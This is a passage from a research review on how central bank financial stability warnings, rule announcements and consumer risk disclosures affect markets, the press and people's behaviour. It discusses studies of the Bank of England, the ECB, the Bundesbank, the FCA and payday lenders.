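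Looking at each report separately was sensible because an average can hide reactions that cancel out. If half the reports raise bank shares by 2 percent and half lower them by 2 percent, the average is zero even though every report contained news. The individual results make such canceling unlikely.

Sowerbutts and colleagues offer three possible explanations, which they say are hard to distinguish with formal statistics. Investors may have anticipated the content, or they may have needed more than a few days to work out what complicated policies meant for banks. The implications may also be too diffuse to show up in a simple movement of share prices.

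They found some evidence that investors anticipate the content of the reports. When the Bank's Financial Policy Committee raised the countercyclical capital buffer to 0.5 percent in the summer of 2017, it announced that it expected to raise it to 1 percent in November, which it did. An investor who had read the first announcement had no reason to trade on the second. The economists also found tentative signs that the tone of the previous report and changes in the economy, such as growth, predict a report's tone. The Bank also shares its views between reports, through the committee's statements and its members' speeches.

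The larger effects that Born and colleagues found several weeks after publication are consistent with markets absorbing the reports slowly. But a small error in the benchmark would distort these estimates most, so they are only weak evidence.

The third explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the method can remove the reaction it is meant to measure. Suppose a report on household debt worries investors about the whole economy, and the market falls 1 percent. The bank share from the first example falls 1.2 percent, as it normally would when the market falls that much. Its abnormal return is therefore zero, and the event study shows no reaction even though the report moved the whole market. This is more likely to happen with a warning about systemic risk than with news about one bank's profits.

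The British result may be consistent with the one from 37 central banks, because the effects on returns in the 2011 draft came mainly from emerging economies, where investors perhaps have fewer other sources of analysis. The British result also does not apply to the period before Northern Rock, since all 16 reports date from after the crisis, when investors had good reason to follow banks closely.

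Newer research on Britain has produced less clear-cut results. Jbir (2025), in *Does financial stability communication affect financial asset prices?*, studied the Bank of England's communication on financial stability between 2013 and 2018 and found negative average abnormal returns for banks and other financial firms. Tone mattered only when the communication said more than usual about policy decisions. In an earlier article, *Financial stability communication*, Jbir (2024) found that the market reaction depended on the content of the Bank's communication, but not on its frequency, scheduling or form.

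These results seem to conflict with those of Harris and colleagues, whose sample covers most of the same years. Part of the difference may be that Jbir studied the Bank's communication more broadly, while Harris and colleagues studied only its reports. But Jbir also found that abnormal returns tended to be positive before the 2016 referendum and negative after it, which makes the reaction difficult to interpret. Investors might have started to read the Bank's communication differently, or the referendum might have changed what returns were normal for bank shares.

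### Announcements that come with rules

If words matter more when they accompany decisions, announcements of rules should have clearer effects. *The effects of macroprudential policy announcements on systemic risk* (Bluwstein and Patozi, 2024) tested this with 44 announcements from 2009 to 2019 that affected British banks. They covered areas including bank capital, liquidity, mortgage limits and taxes on banks, and some came in the Bank's reports.

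The economists began with an event study of the six largest listed banks, covering the day before each announcement through the day after. They classed 19 of the 44 dates as surprises because bank shares or the cost of insuring against a bank's default moved significantly. Then they searched news archives and dropped 11 dates on which other important news had come out. One was January 19, 2009, when regulators published new capital rules and Royal Bank of Scotland lost 67 percent of its market value just after announcing record losses. That left eight surprises, seven of them tighter than investors had expected and one looser.

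For these eight, they measured the change in a stress index that combines price swings and borrowing costs across money markets, bonds, foreign exchange and shares. The index fell by about 0.5 standard deviations after a tighter-than-expected announcement, reaching its low after about 36 trading days. By comparison, it rose by about 3 standard deviations at the height of the global financial crisis. Announcements that investors had anticipated lowered it by at most 0.15 standard deviations, and the effect was indistinguishable from zero for most of the period. In *What has macropru ever done for you?*, a 2025 summary for the Bank's staff blog, Bluwstein and Patozi conclude that macroprudential policy "works as intended".

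This study and the British study of reports chose their events differently, so comparing them can't show that investors respond to rules and ignore reports. Harris and colleagues averaged over every report in their period, whereas Bluwstein and Patozi dropped the 25 of their 44 announcement dates on which neither bank shares nor default insurance moved significantly. The same filter would leave only one of the 16 reports, from July 2016, and the check for other news would then remove that one too. A fair comparison would need the average reaction to all 44 announcements, or a set of surprising reports chosen in the same way.

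Choosing surprises by their market reaction also risks mistaking chance market movements for responses to news. One of the eight is significant only at the 10 percent level in the main three-day window. At that level, four or five of 44 announcements would pass by chance even if none contained any news.

Bluwstein and Patozi checked whether markets calm down after any sharp move in bank shares. They drew eight random days on which bank shares had moved by similar amounts, repeated this 1,000 times, and found no effect on stress. Their result also held when they left out any one of the eight surprises. So it seems likely that unexpectedly strict rules reassured investors, though it is less clear how often rules are unexpected.

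Studies elsewhere also find that investors respond to rules. *Effects of macroprudential policy announcements on perceptions of systemic risks* (Duprey, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compiles Canadian measures since the 1980s and finds that announcements can influence how the market views large banks' resilience. *Macroprudential Buffers* (Brøgger) documents that share prices fall when authorities announce capital buffers. Powers may also matter for communication, since *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications* (Londono, Claessens and Correa, 2024) finds that it works better when the central bank sits on a committee with more powers.

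### Lower share prices at safer banks

In the British study, shares in the six banks usually fell when the rules were stricter than expected, even though investors came to see the system as safer. A stricter rule tends to reduce both a bank's chance of failing and what it will earn if it survives, and the lower earnings can push its share price down even as the bank becomes safer.

Suppose shares in a bank will be worth £100 if it survives and £20 if it fails, and that the chance of failure is 5 percent. Ignoring interest and any extra return for bearing risk, the shares are worth 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = £96. A new rule cuts the chance of failure to 3 percent but also reduces profits, so the shares will be worth only £98 if the bank survives. Their price falls to 0.97 × 98 + 0.03 × 20 = £95.66, even though the bank is safer. If the rule had reduced the £100 only to £98.35, the price would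 have stayed at £96, and an event study would have found no reaction to a rule that cut the chance of failure by two fifths.

Bluwstein and Patozi therefore also looked at the cost of insuring against a bank's default, which depends on the bank's chance of failure and not on its profits. If shares fall and the insurance gets cheaper, investors expect the bank to be safer but less profitable. If the insurance gets more expensive instead, they have probably learned that the bank is riskier than they thought. Bluwstein and Patozi caution that few people trade this insurance, so its price can be erratic.

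The closest case to a successful warning in the sample is the Bank of England's announcement on September 25, 2017, that lenders had been too lax in setting money aside for losses on consumer credit and should hold more capital against them. Over three days, shares in the six banks fell by 2.1 percent relative to the benchmark, and the cost of insuring their debt rose by 4.3 percent. Investors apparently took the announcement as information about risk as well as about a rule. The Bank was more specific than a typical report, identifying one failing in one kind of lending and saying what banks should do about it. With only one such case, there is no way to know which of these features mattered.

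### What a missing reaction can show

If bank shares do not move when a central bank publishes a warning, investors probably learned nothing that day that greatly changed their view of what banks were worth compared with other companies. If the central bank considered the warning alarming and new, this means that investors had already heard the news, did not believe it, or did not think it would cost bank shareholders much.

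When a warning in a financial stability report does not move prices, the reason cannot be inferred from prices alone. Investors may have anticipated the warning, in which case an earlier speech may already have moved prices. They may have disbelieved it, which means the issuer lacks credibility with them. Or they may have believed it but expected the losses to fall on other people, in which case no improvement in the text would move prices.

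Financial stability reports are also written for people other than investors, and often mainly for those people. Sowerbutts and colleagues note that the Bank's reports are meant to inform the public about risks, not to affect market prices. A bank's board might read a report and replace some three-month borrowing with longer loans without any visible market reaction. The reverse happened at Northern Rock, where investors were selling the shares short before the run but the directors stood by their business model even afterwards. An event study of the right week might have found a strong reaction among investors, even though the people who could have changed the bank's funding did not do so in time.

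Finding out whether banks ignored a warning requires tracking what the banks did. After the April 2007 report, for example, a researcher could compare the lenders most dependent on market funding with those funded mainly by deposits over the same months, to see how quickly the first group reduced that dependence. But the funding markets closed fifteen weeks after the report, so there is very little to measure.

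## Who reads and reports the European Central Bank's warnings

The people a warning is meant for must come across it before they can act on it, and many will do so through a newspaper, if at all. The ECB has published its Financial Stability Review twice a year since December 2004. Its staff have released some figures on who reads it, but there is much less evidence on how the press covers it.

### Downloads and regular readers

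*Central Bank Communication and Financial Stability* (Andersson, 2017), presented at a seminar for African central bankers, reports how many times the November 2016 issue was downloaded.

| Part of the November 2016 Review | Downloads |
|---|---|
| Full text | 3,121 |
| Article on banks' bad loans | 867 |
| Overview | 357 |
| Each of the three chapters | 189 to 299 |
| Article on banks' business models | 153 |
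| Article on borrowing limits for investment funds | 78 |

The article on bad loans was read far more than the other separate parts, but the ECB had published it a day early, so it is hard to say whether the topic or the early release explains the difference. Germany accounted for 17.9 percent of the readership and the United Kingdom for 12.7 percent. Belgium had a slightly larger share than France, which has about six times its population, presumably because so many EU officials work in Brussels.

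These counts exclude copies obtained through other websites. They also count a file that nobody opened the same as one that a risk officer sent to forty colleagues. Still, 3,121 downloads is only about one for every 110,000 people in the euro area. That is a tiny share of the public, though it could easily include someone at every large bank and every supervisor.

The ECB began promoting the Review on social media in 2018, and Fell and colleagues see early signs that this has raised readership in the first week after publication. The promotion may have helped, but a war or a bank failure would also draw people to both the ECB's posts and the Review. Fell and colleagues also found that people still read the special articles long after publication, especially those on climate change, crypto-assets and AI.

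In May 2024 the ECB surveyed readers of its Financial Stability Review. It sent a questionnaire to known regular readers, including experts at national central banks, market contacts and journalists, and posted it on its website for anyone else. Only 86 people replied, most of them from central banks and financial firms. More than 90 percent agreed at least somewhat that the Review identifies relevant risks, and almost 70 percent said it covered some risks they had not been aware of. The second figure is some evidence against the idea that readers always know about the risks already, although many of the respondents were not investors.

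Over half of respondents thought the Review overstates some risks, and almost 40 percent thought it understates some. More than 85 percent said it influences their policy advice, but only about 15 percent, or around 13 people, said it strongly influences their investment decisions.

Fell and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents may not be typical readers. Even a random sample of 86 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points for a figure of 50 percent. The questions were also about influence in general, and a reader can sincerely report being influenced without being able to name a loan or investment that changed.

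### From the report to the headline

No study appears to have measured how much press coverage financial stability reports get, which of their sentences become headlines, or whether news stories keep their conditions and probabilities. The only evidence comes from individual cases, such as *The Independent*'s 1996 headline "Bad debt looms, banks warned", which presented the Bank of England's remark about a general tendency as a forecast.

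*Fevered Framing of Financial News Fails to Inform*, a commentary published on a business blog, compares three headlines about a single Federal Reserve report. *The New York Times* focused on commercial real estate, *The Washington Post* on stress at banks, and the *Financial Times* on the risk of a credit crunch. Someone who saw only one headline would have had a different idea of the main danger depending on which it was, and none of the headlines indicated how likely the danger was. Newspapers are not always to blame for that omission, since central banks often give no probability for them to report.

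Researchers have measured the coverage of interest-rate policy much more carefully. In *Mark My Words*, Munday and Brookes (2021) studied 1,211 Bank of England communications. They compared newspaper articles mentioning the Bank in the day and a half before each communication with those in the day and a half after, giving more weight to articles whose wording resembled the Bank's. The newspapers, listed on their conference poster, were the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror*, *The Guardian*, *The Sun* and *The Times*.

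A handful of the 351 features of the Bank's texts helped to explain newspaper coverage. Newspapers picked up more from texts with short, simple sentences, words such as "we" and "you", facts and figures, and a first sentence that summarized the message. If this also holds for stability reports, the Bank's April 2007 overview was poorly structured as a warning, because it opened by calling the financial system highly resilient.

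Tong and Cherry (2026), in *Central bank communications that reach the public*, measured how much of a central bank's tone newspapers pick up. They scored interest-rate announcements in Britain, Canada and the United States by how strongly the wording pointed toward higher rates, then subtracted the score of newspaper coverage from the three days before. Roughly 30 to 60 percent of this difference passed into later coverage. For example, if newspapers scored 0.1 and the announcement scored 0.5 on their scale of −1 to +1, later coverage would rise by roughly 0.12 to 0.24.

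The share for stability reports is probably lower, because an interest-rate meeting produces a decision that affects people's mortgages, while a stability report may contain no decision. A tone score also doesn't measure whether a newspaper keeps the conditions in the central bank's statements, since an article could match the bank's tone exactly and still omit all of them.

### Scoring the tone of a report

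A sentiment index is a score for how worried or reassuring a text is. The simplest kind counts words. The list that Correa and colleagues compiled for financial stability reports has 295 negative terms and 96 positive ones, according to Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026), in *From dictionaries to AI*. A program removes common words such as "the", counts the matches and computes

net sentiment = (negative words − positive words) / all remaining words.

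If 20,000 words remain, of which 1,200 are negative and 500 positive, the score is 0.035. A higher score means more concern.

Anyone can reproduce this calculation, but like other word counts, it gives a deepening contraction and an easing one the same score, as noted in the 2026 article. The list also has three times as many negative terms as positive ones, so a score above zero does not by itself prove that a report is gloomy. Changes in the score from one issue to the next are more informative.

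Newer methods classify whole sentences. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial news, labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral. ECB staff also used a GPT model to identify sentences that make a judgment about financial stability, then classify them as backward-looking or forward-looking, and finally as implying rising or falling risk. Only about half of the sentences in the Review pass the first step, though the share has risen markedly since late 2018 as the Review has become shorter.

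Across 43 issues, the correlations between the three indexes ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, so they mostly show the ECB becoming more worried at the same times. The GPT index was usually the most negative because it leaves out descriptive sentences that dilute the other two.

### Two decades of concern

In their 2026 study of nine central banks, Martin and colleagues applied a similar method to the summaries of 319 reports. ChatGPT sorted about 27,100 sentences by topic and scored each one +1 for strong concern, −1 for limited concern or 0 for neutral. A summary of 80 sentences, with 36 showing strong concern and 20 showing limited concern, would score (36 − 20) / 80 = 0.2. The researchers checked up to a tenth of the first results by hand and corrected their instructions when the model repeated a mistake. Other language models gave consistent results.

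The ECB's score showed net concern in every issue from 2004 on. No national central bank in the sample expressed concern as consistently. Austria's central bank was reassuring for most of the years before 2008, while the central banks of most neighboring countries, where banks often belonged to Austrian groups, expressed more concern. The Austrian central bank's tone turned sharply negative once the crisis had begun.

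Martin and colleagues think the reports' general gloom is largely deliberate, because the reports exist to describe risks and many central banks had missed the build-up before 2008. There is also always something to worry about, since risks accumulate in a boom and turn into losses in a slump.

Statements about banks were the main exception, split about evenly between worried, reassuring and unclear. Vague wording can help when plain words could start a bank run, but it leaves readers unsure whether the banks are safe. In a policy brief on the study, Martin, Nagy Mohacsi and Klacso warn that unclear messages can damage credibility.

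Readers cannot tell from a warning that appears in every issue when danger has increased, as the arithmetic in the first section showed. They could still learn something by tracking the degree of concern, because the ECB's index varies and was highest around the global financial crisis, the pandemic and the inflation that followed. Fell and colleagues found in 2024 that the ECB's tone had some early-warning properties, but they had only three episodes of systemic stress to go on. Correa and colleagues studied 30 countries and found that a worsening tone helps to predict banking crises. The global financial crisis accounts for most of that result, so it is less general than the number of countries suggests.

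Constantly expressing concern might also lead people to stop listening. Martin and colleagues call this the "crying wolf" syndrome and report no clear evidence of it. That is only mildly reassuring, because they analyzed what central banks wrote and which rules the authorities adopted, rather than whether people were still listening.

### What tornado warnings suggest about false alarms

The ECB did not ask its readers about false alarms, and financial crises are too rare for a good test of their effect. Tornado warnings allow a better test because they are frequent and people usually know within an hour or so whether a tornado came. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used American data from 1986 to 2004 to compare the casualties from each tornado with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where this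 ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal.

Casualty figures do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning, so surveys are a useful check, but their results conflict. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found no such relationship. People who believed that false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter. In both studies, people's estimates of the false alarm ratio had little relation to the actual ratio.

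The casualty study deserves somewhat more weight because it measures harm rather than relying on what people say they did. False alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings to some extent, but they do not come close to eliminating it.

The effect could be larger in finance. A bank that heeds a warning may give up profit for years, while taking shelter takes a few minutes, so the bank has more reason to become skeptical. The effect could also be smaller, because a warning about high household debt doesn't expire as a tornado warning does, and a banker can rarely say for certain that it was false. Readers may be able to doubt some warnings and still pay attention to them. In the ECB's survey, most respondents thought the ECB overstated some risks, but most also said it influenced their policy advice.

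### Simpler summaries

Central banks have tried to reach more people through layered communication, publishing one message at several levels of detail for different readers. In November 2017 the Bank of England split its Inflation Report, which explained its interest-rate decisions, into three layers. The first was a short announcement with icons for social media, the second was an illustrated summary in plain English, and the third was the full report with a traditional technical summary.

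Bholat, Broughton and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing central bank communications with behavioural insights*, tested whether the plainer layer works. They randomly assigned 2,275 adults, chosen to resemble the British population, to read one of four summaries online. Two were the technical and illustrated summaries. The researchers wrote the other two, a shortened version and a "relatable" version that addressed readers as "you", referred to rising prices instead of inflation, and explained how a weaker pound affected the cost of a holiday. Participants then answered five questions on the content, earning a small payment for each correct answer, and two questions about a friend's household budget.

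| Summary | School grade needed to read it | Correct answers out of 5 | Correct grocery budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 15.3 | 2.0 | 26.5% |
| Illustrated | 7.3 | 2.5 | 29.7% |
| Shortened | 6.2 | 2.6 | 35.0% |
| Relatable | 5.0 | 2.85 | 58.3% |

Guessing would produce about one correct answer out of five. Readers of the technical summary scored about one point above that and readers of the relatable summary almost two, so the improvement relative to chance was larger than the 42 percent gain in the raw score. But even readers of the best summary got two of the five questions wrong.

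The groceries result is less impressive than it looks because the question closely resembled the relatable summary. The summary explained what 2 percent inflation does to the price of a £100 basket of goods, and the question was how much a friend who spends £100 a week on groceries should budget for next year. On a similar question about pay, the share of correct answers rose from about 25 to 40 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of the five main questions was also closer to that of the simpler summaries.

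A second experiment, reported in *Enhancing central bank communications using simple and relatable information* (Bholat, Broughton and colleagues, 2019), tested pictures, plain language and relatable content separately. The two experiments together had 4,521 participants. In slides on the study, Ter Meer, Broughton and colleagues (2019) report that adding pictures to the technical summary raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.22, which could be due to chance. Plain language without pictures raised it to 2.43. With length and reading level held about equal, relatable content raised the score from 2.25 to 2.67.

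Trust was harder to change. Participants rated how trustworthy the information was from 0 to 10. Plain language made no difference to the rating, while relatable content raised it from 6.3 to 6.7. Some participants who gave low ratings in the first experiment said they distrusted the financial system in general, and rewriting a summary will not fix that.

In the first experiment, regular readers of economic news were more likely than others to say they had understood the summary, but they did no better on the questions. This is a reason to doubt surveys that ask readers how well they understand a report. The relatable version was most helpful to people who seldom read such news, which Bholat and colleagues take as support for layering.

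People still have to find the simpler, illustrated summary. In February 2018 the technical summary had 40 percent more page views, and only about a tenth of those who opened the illustrated one expanded its charts.

These texts were all about inflation and interest rates. A stability report has to explain unlikely but severe losses, which Jansen expects to be harder to put simply. In *Getting through*, McMahon and Naylor distinguish complicated wording from complicated ideas. A warning about a bank's dependence on short-term borrowing can use short words and still be hard to follow. In a published comment on the 2019 article, Istrefi (2019) describes a trade-off between simplicity and conveying the central bank's message. Simplifying a risk warning is most likely to remove its conditions and the probability.

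Neither experiment measured behavior. The budgeting questions were about an imaginary friend, and nobody followed the participants to see whether they asked for a raise or changed their spending. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the experiments with the Bank, says the questions still to be explored include whether clearer communication affects people's actual choices and whether it leads to better media reporting.

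## Experiments on investors and borrowers

The Bank of England's experiments with simpler summaries measured only what people understood. *Toothless tiger with claws?* (Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl, 2021), a study by economists at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, also covered what people would do with their money. The economists gave randomly chosen survey respondents a central bank warning about financial stability and compared their expectations and investment choices with those of other respondents. Jansen found that researchers had paid little attention to what central banks tell the public about financial stability, and named this experiment as an exception.

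Participants in the German experiment were randomly chosen to read the warning, so the warning's effect is easier to separate from that of market turmoil than in the share-price studies.

### What the German warning changed

Respondents who received the warning thought a financial crisis was more likely, and they wanted fewer risky assets. Beutel and colleagues trace the second result to a fall in the Sharpe ratio that people expected from shares. This ratio measures how much extra return an investment offers for its risk:

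Sharpe ratio = (expected return − return on a safe asset) / volatility.

Both parts of the ratio got worse. People expected lower returns, and they also saw a greater danger of large losses.

Some invented figures show how these two changes combine. Suppose a saver expects shares to return 6 percent a year with a volatility of 20 percent, while a safe deposit pays 1 percent. The Sharpe ratio is 0.25. After reading a warning, the saver expects 5 percent with a volatility of 22 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.18. A standard formula, named after the economist Robert Merton, gives the share of savings to put into risky assets:

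risky share = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × volatility²)

where γ measures how much the saver dislikes risk. If γ is 3, the risky share falls from 42 to 28 percent. Either change alone would have lowered it only to about a third, so modest revisions on both counts can add up to a large change in what people want to hold.

In another experiment, Beutel and Michael Weber found that people choose hypothetical portfolios based on their beliefs, in line with Merton's model, but overreact to information when forming those beliefs. A strong response to a warning therefore doesn't prove that the warning justified it.

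In newer work with Stockerl, Beutel finds that households change their portfolios only when they come to see extreme losses as more likely. Share prices, by contrast, responded mainly to optimistic reports. The two findings may be compatible, because a household that never reads stability reports can learn from the first warning it sees, even if professional investors cannot.

The warning also led people to deposit a smaller share of their savings at riskier banks. Supervisors would normally welcome this, because a bank that loses deposits when it takes risks has a reason to take fewer. At a bad time, though, the same response starts a run. The invented bank in the first section had £55 million of deposits and £5 million of capital. If its depositors moved a tenth of their money elsewhere, it would have to raise £5.5 million. It could probably borrow that in a calm year. If it had to sell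 mortgages at 10 percent below their value instead, it would lose about £0.6 million, or an eighth of its capital.

Depositors outside an experiment would also need to know which banks are riskier, and central banks have good reason not to tell them.

### From the questionnaire to the bank account

Respondents in the German experiment received the warning as part of a survey, but most savers never see one. A warning's average effect across the population is roughly its average effect on readers multiplied by the share of people who read it. If a warning lowers readers' risky share by 14 percentage points, as in the example above, and one adult in 1,000 reads it, the average across all adults falls by 0.014 points. Doubling the warning's effect on readers would increase that drop to 0.028 points, while getting the original text to one adult in ten would increase it to 1.4 points.

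The people whom warnings influence most may also be the hardest to reach. In a later information experiment by Metiu and Stockerl (2024) about policy announcements during the COVID-19 pandemic, the effects came mainly from households that were less exposed to the pandemic's economic consequences and knew less about them. This makes sense, since people who already know the news have no reason to change their beliefs. But people who know little about the economy presumably don't download central bank reports.

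Moving money in a questionnaire is easier than moving it in real life. Selling real shares can mean paying fees or tax, and often admitting a mistake. People who take more risk in survey tasks do tend to own more shares, but this doesn't show that the size of a survey response predicts how much people will actually sell. Some respondents may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

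People in these experiments typically make their choices within minutes of reading the text, so their answers also don't show how long an effect lasts. A real saver might not review a portfolio until months later. In research on interest-rate announcements, Jansen notes that central bank messages shift the public's inflation expectations mainly in controlled experiments, and that an effect outside them is far from certain.

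Each respondent chose as if share prices would stay the same, but if all German households tried to sell shares in the same month, prices would fall until someone bought them. Households that sold to each other would not reduce their combined risk.

Beutel and Ehsan Azarmsa have studied this wider setting in a theoretical model. In the model, public information has more effect early in an asset-price boom, before optimistic investors have become set in their views. Disclosure can also do harm when investors interpret the same news very differently, because it can widen their disagreement and make them share risks less well. The model suggests that a central bank should not assume that publishing more is better, though a model cannot show how often disclosure does harm.

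### Telling traders how many clients lose

Warnings on financial products reach people much closer to a decision. A contract for difference (CFD) is a bet on the price of something the trader does not own, such as a currency or a share index. The trader puts down only part of the amount at stake. With €1,000 down on a €20,000 position, a 1 percent fall in the price costs €200, and a 5 percent fall wipes out the deposit.

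In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, began requiring sellers of contracts for difference (CFDs) to tell retail clients what percentage of their retail accounts lose money. *Almost 80 percent of retail traders are unprofitable*, an article on the trading website Babypips, quotes the standard warning of "a high risk of losing money rapidly due to leverage", which is followed by the seller's own figure. These figures have ranged from 74 to 89 percent, according to *Trading is a losing game*, an audit of deceptive design in the practice modes of CFD trading apps.

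The share of clients who lose money did not obviously fall after the rule. Before it, a study by Ireland's central bank of 35,000 clients of brokers based there found that 75 percent lost money in 2013 and 2014, with losses averaging €6,900 (Slav, 2015, *75% of CFDs Traders Lose on Their Bets*). *Analysing CFD Retail Investors' Performance in a Post MiFID II Environment* (Peshev, 2021) found that more than 80 percent of a sample of clients of EU-regulated firms were losing money.

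But this share is a poor measure of whether the warning worked. Suppose that without a warning, 10,000 people would open accounts and 8,000 of them would lose money. If the warning deters 2,000 of the 10,000 at random, 8,000 people open accounts and 6,400 lose money. The losing share is still 80 percent, although 1,600 people have avoided a loss. The share could even rise if the warning mainly deters cautious people, who might have traded less recklessly than the rest.

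The number of new accounts and the amounts at stake would be more informative, but they would not settle the question either. The European regulator introduced the warning along with limits on leverage and a guarantee that clients could not lose more than they had put in. A drop in trading could come from any of these measures. Regulators could have isolated the warning's effect by requiring a random selection of sellers to display the loss figure a few months before the rest.

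The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over part of the FSA's work in 2013, restricted CFD sales in 2019. Lewis Silkin's *FCA issues warnings to consumers and investors about contracts for differences* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports the FCA's estimate that the accompanying protections, such as leverage limits, keep nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake. The FCA values this protection at between £267 million and £451 million. These figures come from its policy statement on the restriction, so they are presumably forecasts and not a count of what happened afterwards.

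Some firms now press retail clients to register as professionals, who get less protection, or send them to related companies in countries with weaker rules. These efforts suggest that the limits reduce the firms' business.

Large losses continue even where such limits apply. Australia has capped leverage on CFDs since 2021, yet 133,674 retail clients there lost money on them in the financial year 2023–24, with net losses of more than A$458 million, according to *Risky business* (2026), a report by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). ASIC reviewed the whole sector and secured the return of over A$39 million to investors, which is less than a tenth of that single year's losses.

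A reader can also believe the loss figure and still trade. Someone who learns that 80 percent of clients lose money may expect to be among the other 20 percent, and people who open an account to speculate may be especially likely to think so. A warning could instead describe the client's own risk. Peshev found that having little money in the account and committing a large part of it to open positions were among the biggest contributors to losses. The seller knows both facts about each client, so before a trade it could state, for example, that the client would lose the entire deposit if the price fell 5 percent.

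### British trials of warnings and added steps

Financial Planning Today's *High risk investment warnings may need strengthening* reported an FCA survey in which 45 percent of people who chose their own investments did not know they could lose some money. A good warning should be able to correct this misunderstanding.

The FCA's *Choosing wisely* (2020) used online experiments to study how people respond to advertisements for high-risk investments. One concern was mini-bonds, which are loans to companies and are often advertised as paying very high returns. The second experiment tested risk warnings, and the FCA describes the effect of a new warning as temporary.

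Three more online experiments followed. FCA's *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* describes some of the changes. One warning emphasized losses, because people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and another pointed out that few people buy high-risk investments. The researchers also added "decision points", where a buyer has to stop and read short questions and answers about the main risks or tick boxes. Delias, Farghly and colleagues, in *Improving outcomes for consumers considering investing in high-risk investments*, summarize the results:

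| What the FCA tested | Effect on understanding | Effect on stated choices |
|---|---|---|
| New risk warnings | Better understanding of risk | Fewer people would recommend the investment to a friend |
| Decision points while buying | Better understanding and better judgments of how risky the investment was | Fewer people would recommend it to a friend |
| Decision points on the eligibility form | Not the main result | Fewer people declared themselves eligible to invest |

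The effects on understanding are consistent, but none of these studies measured how much money people invested. In their research note on decision points, *Pausing, reading, and reflecting*, Farghly, Hayes and colleagues (2022) measured comprehension, perceived riskiness, willingness to recommend the investment and whether people opened further information about risk. People give up nothing by saying they would not recommend an investment. Their answer may reflect a real change of opinion, but plenty of people buy things they would hesitate to recommend.

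The eligibility result comes closest to measuring an actual decision, because if fewer people declare themselves eligible, fewer can buy. British rules let firms promote some high-risk investments only to people in certain categories, such as the wealthy or the experienced, and buyers declare for themselves that they qualify.

But it matters who stops at this point. Suppose 100 people would normally declare themselves eligible, and 40 of them do not qualify. If an added step reduces the number to 80, the headline result is the same whoever drops out. The step works very well if all 20 are unqualified. If it is merely a nuisance and people drop out at random, it removes about 8 people who do not qualify and 12 who do.

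The FCA then changed its rules. The new main warnings date from December 2022 and most of the other measures from February 2023, according to *Promotion of High Risk Investments* (2023), a law firm's guide. The standard warning now begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest". The other measures include a ban on inducements to invest, stricter tests of whether a product suits the buyer, and a 24-hour wait for people buying from a firm for the first time.

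None of the three experiments tested that wait. It could well help someone buying on impulse or under pressure from a salesperson. It does less for someone who has misunderstood the product, because they will probably still misunderstand it a day later. The wait took effect alongside several other measures, so a later fall in sales would not show how much the wait had contributed.

Investment companies have run their own trials with the opposite aim, arguing that the usual warnings frighten people away from ordinary investments that would suit them. The *Risk Warnings Summary Report* (2024) from TISA, a British industry body, describes an experiment in which adding long-run returns to a risk warning raised the amount invested by 21 percent among women and 7 percent among men. The effect was stronger among people with low financial confidence.

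Vanguard, a large fund company, tested different wording on real customers who were opening a tax-free investment account. According to the commentary *Reframing Risk*, the reworded version cut the dropout rate by 23 percent. If 40 out of 100 customers had dropped out before, about 31 would drop out with the new wording.

Companies that sell investments want this result, and it concerns removing a deterrent from a mainstream product. Still, Vanguard observed customers making an actual decision, so its trial is better evidence that wording affects behavior than the FCA's trials are. In December 2025 the FCA published what it expects of firms when they explain investment risk to the public. At the time, the consultancy Wisdom Council (2026) was testing alternatives to the standard warning.

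Layout can affect investors' decisions even when the facts stay the same. In an experiment with real mutual funds, *Beyond Information* (Hillenbrand and Schmelzer, 2015) found that visual distraction in the disclosure document led people to expect less variable returns, invest more and gather less correct information. A study for the German government concluded that the best place for the official warning on information sheets for certain investments was the top of the first page, directly under the title, and that making the warning more visible would most benefit people with poor financial knowledge.

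### Loan costs on a cash envelope

The best evidence of a lasting change in behavior comes from payday loan borrowers. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that is due on the borrower's next payday, often two weeks later. Many borrowers renew it several times and pay a new fee each time.

Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse ran a field experiment with a national chain of payday lenders in the United States, reported in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011). Customers received their cash in an envelope, and the economists varied the text printed on it. One version compared the annual interest rate on a payday loan with the rates on other kinds of credit. Another described how often typical borrowers renew their loans before paying them off. A third showed how the fees on a $300 loan add up, from $45 after two weeks to $90 after a month, $180 after two months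 and $270 after three. It also gave the much lower cost of borrowing the same amount on a credit card.

The dollar version reduced borrowing from the chain by about 11 percent over the next four months. The other two had smaller and less certain effects, and the comparison of annual rates did not reliably reduce borrowing.

The annual rate and the dollar fees describe the same loan. A $45 fee on $300 is 15 percent for two weeks, or 390 percent over the 26 two-week periods in a year. But a borrower who plans to repay in two weeks can easily dismiss an annual rate as irrelevant. The dollar figures show how much the borrower will have to pay if that plan fails. After three months, the borrower has paid $270 in fees and still owes the original $300.

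Customers received the envelope with the cash, too late to affect the loan they had just taken out but before they decided whether to repay or renew it.

This experiment avoids most of the weaknesses of the German one, since the loans were real and the economists followed borrowers for months. The lender's records would not include loans that people took from a competitor instead, so total borrowing may have fallen by less than 11 percent. Even with the most effective envelope, customers still borrowed roughly nine tenths as much. Many presumably had a bill to pay and no cheaper source of money, which the wording of a warning cannot change.

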